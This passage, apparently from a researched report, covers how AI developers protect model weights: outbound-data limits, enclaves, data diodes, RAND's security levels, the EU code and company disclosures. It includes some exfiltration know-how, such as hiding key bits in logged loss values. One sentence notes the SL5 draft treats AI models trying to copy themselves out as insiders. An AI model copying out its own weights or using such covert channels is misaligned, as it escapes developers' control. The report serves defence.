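| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 400 KB per hour | 571 years | 143 years | 36 years |

The smaller copies matter because a thief doesn't need the full model. RAND warns that models still work decently at 4 bits per weight. Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token, and a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

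The 25 kbit/s row matches another of RAND's examples, in which data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size may leave each year over all connections combined. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB, or a fifth of the 4-bit copy. An operator who wants to limit the total to 5 percent of the 4-bit copy has to reduce the rate to about 6 kbit/s.

Hardware should enforce the limit, such as a cable that cannot carry data faster than the limit allows. Someone with root access can change a software setting, but can't speed up such a cable remotely. The limit also holds if nobody notices the theft, which is why Thiergart and colleagues treat it as the last barrier when monitoring fails.

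A moderate limit still depends on monitoring. Ding's uploads went on for about a year, so an insider sending out a 4-bit copy at 1 Mbit/s, which takes 46 days, could finish before anyone noticed. RAND suggests running software inside the protected area that constantly tries to send data out, to test whether the barriers work. It also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when anyone opens it, though many experts doubt that such traps work. Colleagues can also help detect theft. A US Defense Department study that RAND cites found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

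### When the outputs are as large as the model

Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. If it isn't, they say, the developer needs other controls.

This could become a problem for a company that uses its models as researchers, the main use they have in mind. Suppose 1,000 copies of the 2 TB model each write 50 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token. Together they produce 200 KB per second, which requires a 1.6 Mbit/s link. The same link could carry the 4-bit weights out in 29 days.

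The developer can shrink the output before it leaves the enclave. Models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting these inside the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine tenths of the tokens, the link can be ten times slower, and the theft would take 290 days. They also suggest combining results into summaries, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments that less capable models outside the enclave carry out.

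Limits on outbound data do little to protect a small model. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, and someone could copy it out over a 1 Mbit/s link in about nine hours. RAND accepts that these limits may stop being useful if models of that size become dangerous.

The limit also doesn't protect encryption keys. Training programs commonly log the loss after each step, and a malicious program could hide about 13 bits in the last four digits of each logged number. It would need 300 billion entries to send out the 4-bit weights, but only 20 for a 32-byte key. Someone who had already copied the encrypted checkpoint from shared storage could then decrypt it outside. The encrypted checkpoints therefore have to stay inside the enclave as well, or any copies outside must be encrypted with data keys that the researcher's jobs never receive.

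Research secrets are small too. If each page were 100 KB, the 2,000 pages that Ding took would transfer over a 1 Mbit/s link in under half an hour. RAND's separate framework for protecting algorithmic insights lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

### A data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a stricter design for running trained models. The building would serve only this purpose and have as few features as possible. Its main protections are strict partitioning, which separates the system into parts with controlled connections between them, and data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other is an example of a data diode. The design also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves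 as specified.

A diode doesn't stop theft by itself, because an inference service has to return answers and weights could leave over the same outbound link. The diode stops an attacker from sending commands back through that link. Partitioning has to keep the weights away from the link, and the proofs are meant to show that the connections between partitions pass on only what they should.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for an AI data centre that has to resist attacks by a state. The data centre has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and strict control over what enters the building. Its users have to tolerate delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

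Fixed software suits a finished model but not training, where both the weights and the code keep changing. Large clusters also need technicians to replace failed parts, which is hard with minimal staff on site. The design would also hurt an ordinary chat service, whose customers expect immediate answers over the internet. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

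It also claims that developers could build such centres today with proven technology. That is plausible for diodes and partitioning, but RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as next steps, so the complete system still has to be proven in operation.

### What the restrictions cost researchers

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and thought legitimate work would hardly suffer. Others called them ineffective and very harmful to research. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. Someone who asks a model questions needs only a few kilobytes of text and would barely notice a limit, while someone who studies its internal calculations may need terabytes.

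**Interpretability.** Suppose the 2 TB model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token. Recording them all produces 3.2 MB per token, which takes 26 seconds to send over a 1 Mbit/s link. A study of a million tokens would need almost 300 days to export its data. Thiergart and colleagues propose moving data-heavy work into the enclave, so that only the results cross the boundary, which might be a table of a few kilobytes. But the analysis program then needs review and a signature, and researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have explored the data. Popular software for this work also gives its users full access to the weights, so it fails RAND's test for permitted interfaces and would need replacing.

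Engineers can often debug a crash outside the enclave by reproducing it with random weights. This doesn't work for a fault that depends on what the model has learned, such as a sudden rise in loss after two months of training, so they have to send in one signed diagnostic program after another. If each approval takes a day, ten attempts take ten days. A run that costs $78 million over three months costs about $870,000 per day, so waiting for signatures could be more expensive than the 13 percent slowdown measured for confidential computing. A supervised room of the kind RAND describes would let engineers try things immediately, but the draft's ban on interactive coding rules it out inside an enclave.

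To keep code changes fast, Thiergart and colleagues allow researchers to run unreviewed code in the wider network, where they can try new ideas on less sensitive models. Only code that needs the protected weights has to go through the full review process. This should work well for ideas whose value shows on a small model, but it helps less with problems that appear only at full scale. Reviewers who face ten urgent changes a day may also start approving them without reading closely.

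**Training across sites.** If two enclaves each train a replica of the 2 TB model, they normally have to combine 2 TB of gradients after every step. Over a 1 Mbit/s link, one exchange would take 185 days. Couriers carrying encrypted drives could make one exchange a day, but that allows only about 90 in a three-month run. Thiergart and colleagues say reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, might tolerate daily exchanges. They call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules. They also leave open whether several encryption devices in series could make a long-distance link safe enough against a state. A developer that can't fit the whole run into one site would have to find a new training method or accept a much weaker limit.

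## What do security standards require, and how well do AI companies protect weights?

Encrypting stored weights is a basic requirement in the published standards. The stricter levels mostly limit who can reach the decrypted weights, how many copies exist and how data can leave. Outsiders have few ways to check whether companies meet these requirements. The most specific public evidence is a December 2026 press report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the level meant to stop criminals and insiders. Defending against a capable state's hackers would require much stronger security.

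### How RAND built its scale

Companies, journalists and other researchers have widely adopted the five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts to build it. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

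RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It also listed 38 ways to get closer to the weights, ranging from phishing and bribery to a military takeover of the building. It included most of these because attackers have already used them. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to emerge, and a few because several experts knew of cases that never became public.

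The experts judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Success meant getting closer to the weights, so the scores are not the probability of losing a model. According to RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the best-resourced states would have more than an 80 percent chance. These estimates are for one operation against an average technology company with basic security. If one attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67 percent chance of at least one success.

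RAND assigned defences to security levels largely by score. It put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses, then adjusted the placements with the experts. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states, so a company can reach SL3 without specific defences against them.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed about details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones contribute most to security. Readers therefore can't use the scale to work out how much of a company's protection comes from encryption.

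### What each level asks about keys and copies

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists what RAND adds for encryption, keys and copies.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption and keys | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks | Mostly in standard cloud data centres, with access logged |
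| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a key management system; decryption requires authentication | On servers only, never laptops; the company blocks or searches for copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keys and weights on machines that no less secure application or other organisation uses | In a few centrally managed places; staff cannot add more |
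| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Confidential computing, with a key that never leaves the trusted execution environment | In physically separate setups with hardware limits on outbound data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | On an isolated network, or in special devices that cannot output the weights |

Encrypted drives satisfy SL1's storage requirement, but it's less clear whether they satisfy SL2's. RAND wants decryption to depend on a password or authentication device, so that the protection is cryptographic and doesn't rely only on software permission checks. Having an administrator type a passphrase when a storage server starts arguably meets the wording, but a key service that checks each job fits RAND's purpose much better.

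SL2 also doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, and up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.

The size of these groups matters because one dishonest or compromised person may be enough for a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the model or letting someone else do it. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 63 percent. With 100 people it is under 10 percent, and with 20 it is 2 percent. This calculation assumes that people act independently and treats all access as equal, although a limit on output makes each person's access less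 useful to a thief.

SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights and forbids sharing machines with other organisations. Taken literally, this means a developer that rents a cluster must include its cloud provider's staff in its security plans. If a provider's administrator can read a host's memory during training, a third party has access to the weights. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4's storage requirements.

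For SL4, RAND says the weights should be encrypted with a key that a trusted execution environment generates and never releases. Code inside the environment may decrypt the weights and run inference, but may output only the model's answers. This is workable for a finished model. During training, however, if a host failed, its key would be lost and the replacement host couldn't decrypt the last checkpoint. A training cluster therefore needs a service that releases keys to new machines after attestation, which doesn't strictly meet SL4. RAND also calls for protection against physical attacks, which makers of commercial accelerators still don't promise.

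The SL5 rule on lost keys is even stricter. If the key is lost, there must be no other way to retrieve the data. This rules out the emergency access that worried RAND's interviewees, and probably also an offline backup key divided among custodians. A developer could instead keep copies at separate sites under separate keys, though each extra copy would give attackers another target.

### Counting independent layers

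RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the experts responsible believe it would hold even if all the others failed completely.

If each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing and the layers fail independently, two will both fail 1 percent of the time and four will all fail 0.01 percent of the time. These figures don't hold if the layers share a weakness. Encrypting both the drives and the files gives two layers against someone who steals a disk, provided the keys are separate. It gives no protection against someone with root on a host that is training the model, because the unencrypted weights are already in memory. An organisation that counts its security products, rather than the separate failures an attacker would need, can therefore believe it has four layers when one compromised administrator account would get past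 them all.

### From levels to checklists

RAND's 2024 benchmarks were meant to inform security teams and were not a complete standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, is much closer to one. Its 262 controls are adapted from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US government agencies use. They address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company should be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

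RAND has been optimistic about schedules before. In May 2024, it named seven priorities, including centralising copies of the weights, reducing the number of people with access and adopting confidential computing. None was widely in place, but RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year. More than two years later, companies had reportedly still not reached SL3. This suggests that the obstacles include cost and inconvenience, which recommending more controls won't remove.

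A separate RAND guide, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), is broader and less demanding. It offers safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life. For model weights, its controls include encryption at rest and in transit, hardware-based encryption of stored weights, and regular backups in secure locations. A company could meet all three with self-encrypting drives and a nightly backup, even though the drives return plaintext to anyone with permission to read the files.

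The list also recommends encryption for both confidentiality and integrity. The usual drive encryption provides only confidentiality, but a separate control in the same list covers integrity through hashes, checksums and digital signatures. When a company says it uses encryption, a buyer or auditor still has to ask which method it uses and who can get the key.

### The SL5 draft

The most ambitious document, the SL5 standard, is still a first draft. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The task force's technical side has about 100 participants, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer are listed in the acknowledgements, with a note that being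 listed doesn't mean endorsing the contents, so their help doesn't commit either company to the draft.

The draft's assumed attacker is a group of roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use a state's infrastructure and the access it has built up over decades. Such a group might place someone in a job at the company, compromise a component before delivery or break into the building. The draft also classes AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider, although it doesn't yet include defences specific to them.

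The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It therefore started with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new accelerator features. Later versions will add most of the ordinary security controls, so a company can't yet certify itself against the draft.

Staff vetting is one of the main open questions. The draft has five tiers of sensitivity, each with deeper background checks and closer monitoring than the last. Thiergart and colleagues say this is the closest a private employer can get to government clearance, but they aren't sure it's enough. Companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers to learn whether a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant.

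The draft requires encrypted links between sites to use two devices in series from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product would leave the other intact. But if both devices use the same elliptic curve to agree on keys, a mathematical break in that curve would defeat both. Given the cryptography warnings of December 2026, operators should check that the two devices use different algorithms or that both use post-quantum methods.

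### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal requirement. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The security commitments cover only the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined.

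In the security appendix, signatories commit to encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security, and to keeping the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip attached to a computer. They may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when powered off. They also commit to keeping a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and to using confidential computing where appropriate. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

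A training job breaks the memory rule if it writes an unencrypted temporary checkpoint to a host's local drive. A crash dump that saves plaintext weights to disk also breaks the rule, as does a file system that caches decrypted data on a local drive.

The rule on keys is harder to apply, because a Trusted Platform Module belongs to one computer, while a training job may need the same data keys on 1,000 hosts. A central key service with a hardware security module would suit this better, and a company could reasonably argue that it achieves the same objective.

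A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing it, so the exemption makes sense for security. The exemption is harder to apply, because a model can be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at a few dangerous ones.

### What companies have disclosed

In 2024, OpenAI proposed encrypting weights for particular GPUs, but the proposal is not evidence of what protections the company had in place. Later reports describe actual practice in more detail, though they rely mostly on unnamed sources.

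In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security. The company had started in 2024 and moved faster after its Chinese competitor DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of that report, OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems disconnected from the internet and put fingerprint readers on some rooms. To protect the weights, it allowed no internet connections without specific approval. Staff on the o1 model had to check that a colleague was also working on it before discussing it in shared office space.

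Blocking outbound connections by default would stop a researcher from uploading a checkpoint to a personal cloud account, unless the researcher could use an approved connection or get a new one approved. It wouldn't stop someone from physically removing a drive. Babel's summary doesn't cover encryption keys or how many people can read the weights, so it doesn't show how much an insider could take.

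William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His account is first-hand, but he is a critic of the company and was describing a time before the tightening that the Financial Times described.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers with advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. The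 admission is more convincing than the claim about competitors, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

### The December 2026 ratings

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Protothema attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it independently, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

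One named expert, Brianna Rosen, supports the rating. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In the same coverage, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and should have to. These comments and Anthropic's own admission make the general picture fairly credible, at least for Anthropic.

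In the replies that Protothema reports, the companies did not dispute the rating. Anthropic called for more investment in defending against state-backed threats and for cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

The rating is less informative about encryption. A company could encrypt every checkpoint, keep all its keys in a key service and still fall short of SL3 because 200 people can run unrestricted code on the weights. It could also fall short because of something outside the cluster, such as its checks on suppliers. The reports don't identify which requirements either company failed. RAND's own experts disagreed about the details of SL3, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a company met it or fell slightly short.

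Being slightly below SL3 is still serious in a shared cluster, because SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Reaching a higher level would be expensive. According to The Free Press Journal, Rosen said it would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling supply chains more tightly and restricting employees' access. These measures could also slow the development of new models.

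### Would encryption have prevented the known cases?

Publicly known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public cases do show which attack routes encryption would have blocked.

Two leaks involved actual weights. Meta released its first LLaMA model in early 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and within days someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

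Encrypting the developers' own storage would not have prevented either leak, because both companies had given outsiders usable copies. A system that releases keys only to approved hardware and software might have stopped the Mistral leak, if the customer only needed to run the model. It would have been a poor fit for LLaMA because Meta wanted researchers to study and modify the weights, which is hard to do through software that never reveals them.

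The other two cases did not concern stolen weights. Linwei Ding took documents about Google's chips and software that he could open with his normal credentials, so encrypting them would not have stopped him. Such knowledge is also harder to protect than a model because it is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, as RAND points out in its work on algorithmic insights. Encrypting a checkpoint would not have protected conversations from the alleged attempt to bug OpenAI either.

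The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, is a closer match for the theft of encrypted weights than breaches within the AI industry. LastPass encrypted its backups. According to RAND, the attack began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had existed for more than two years. The attackers got into the employee's corporate vault, which contained keys to the backups. Someone who wanted to steal an encrypted model could also target an employee with access to its keys. If the wrapping keys had been in a hardware security module, the attackers could not have copied them from the vault, though they might still have used the employee's access to request data keys.
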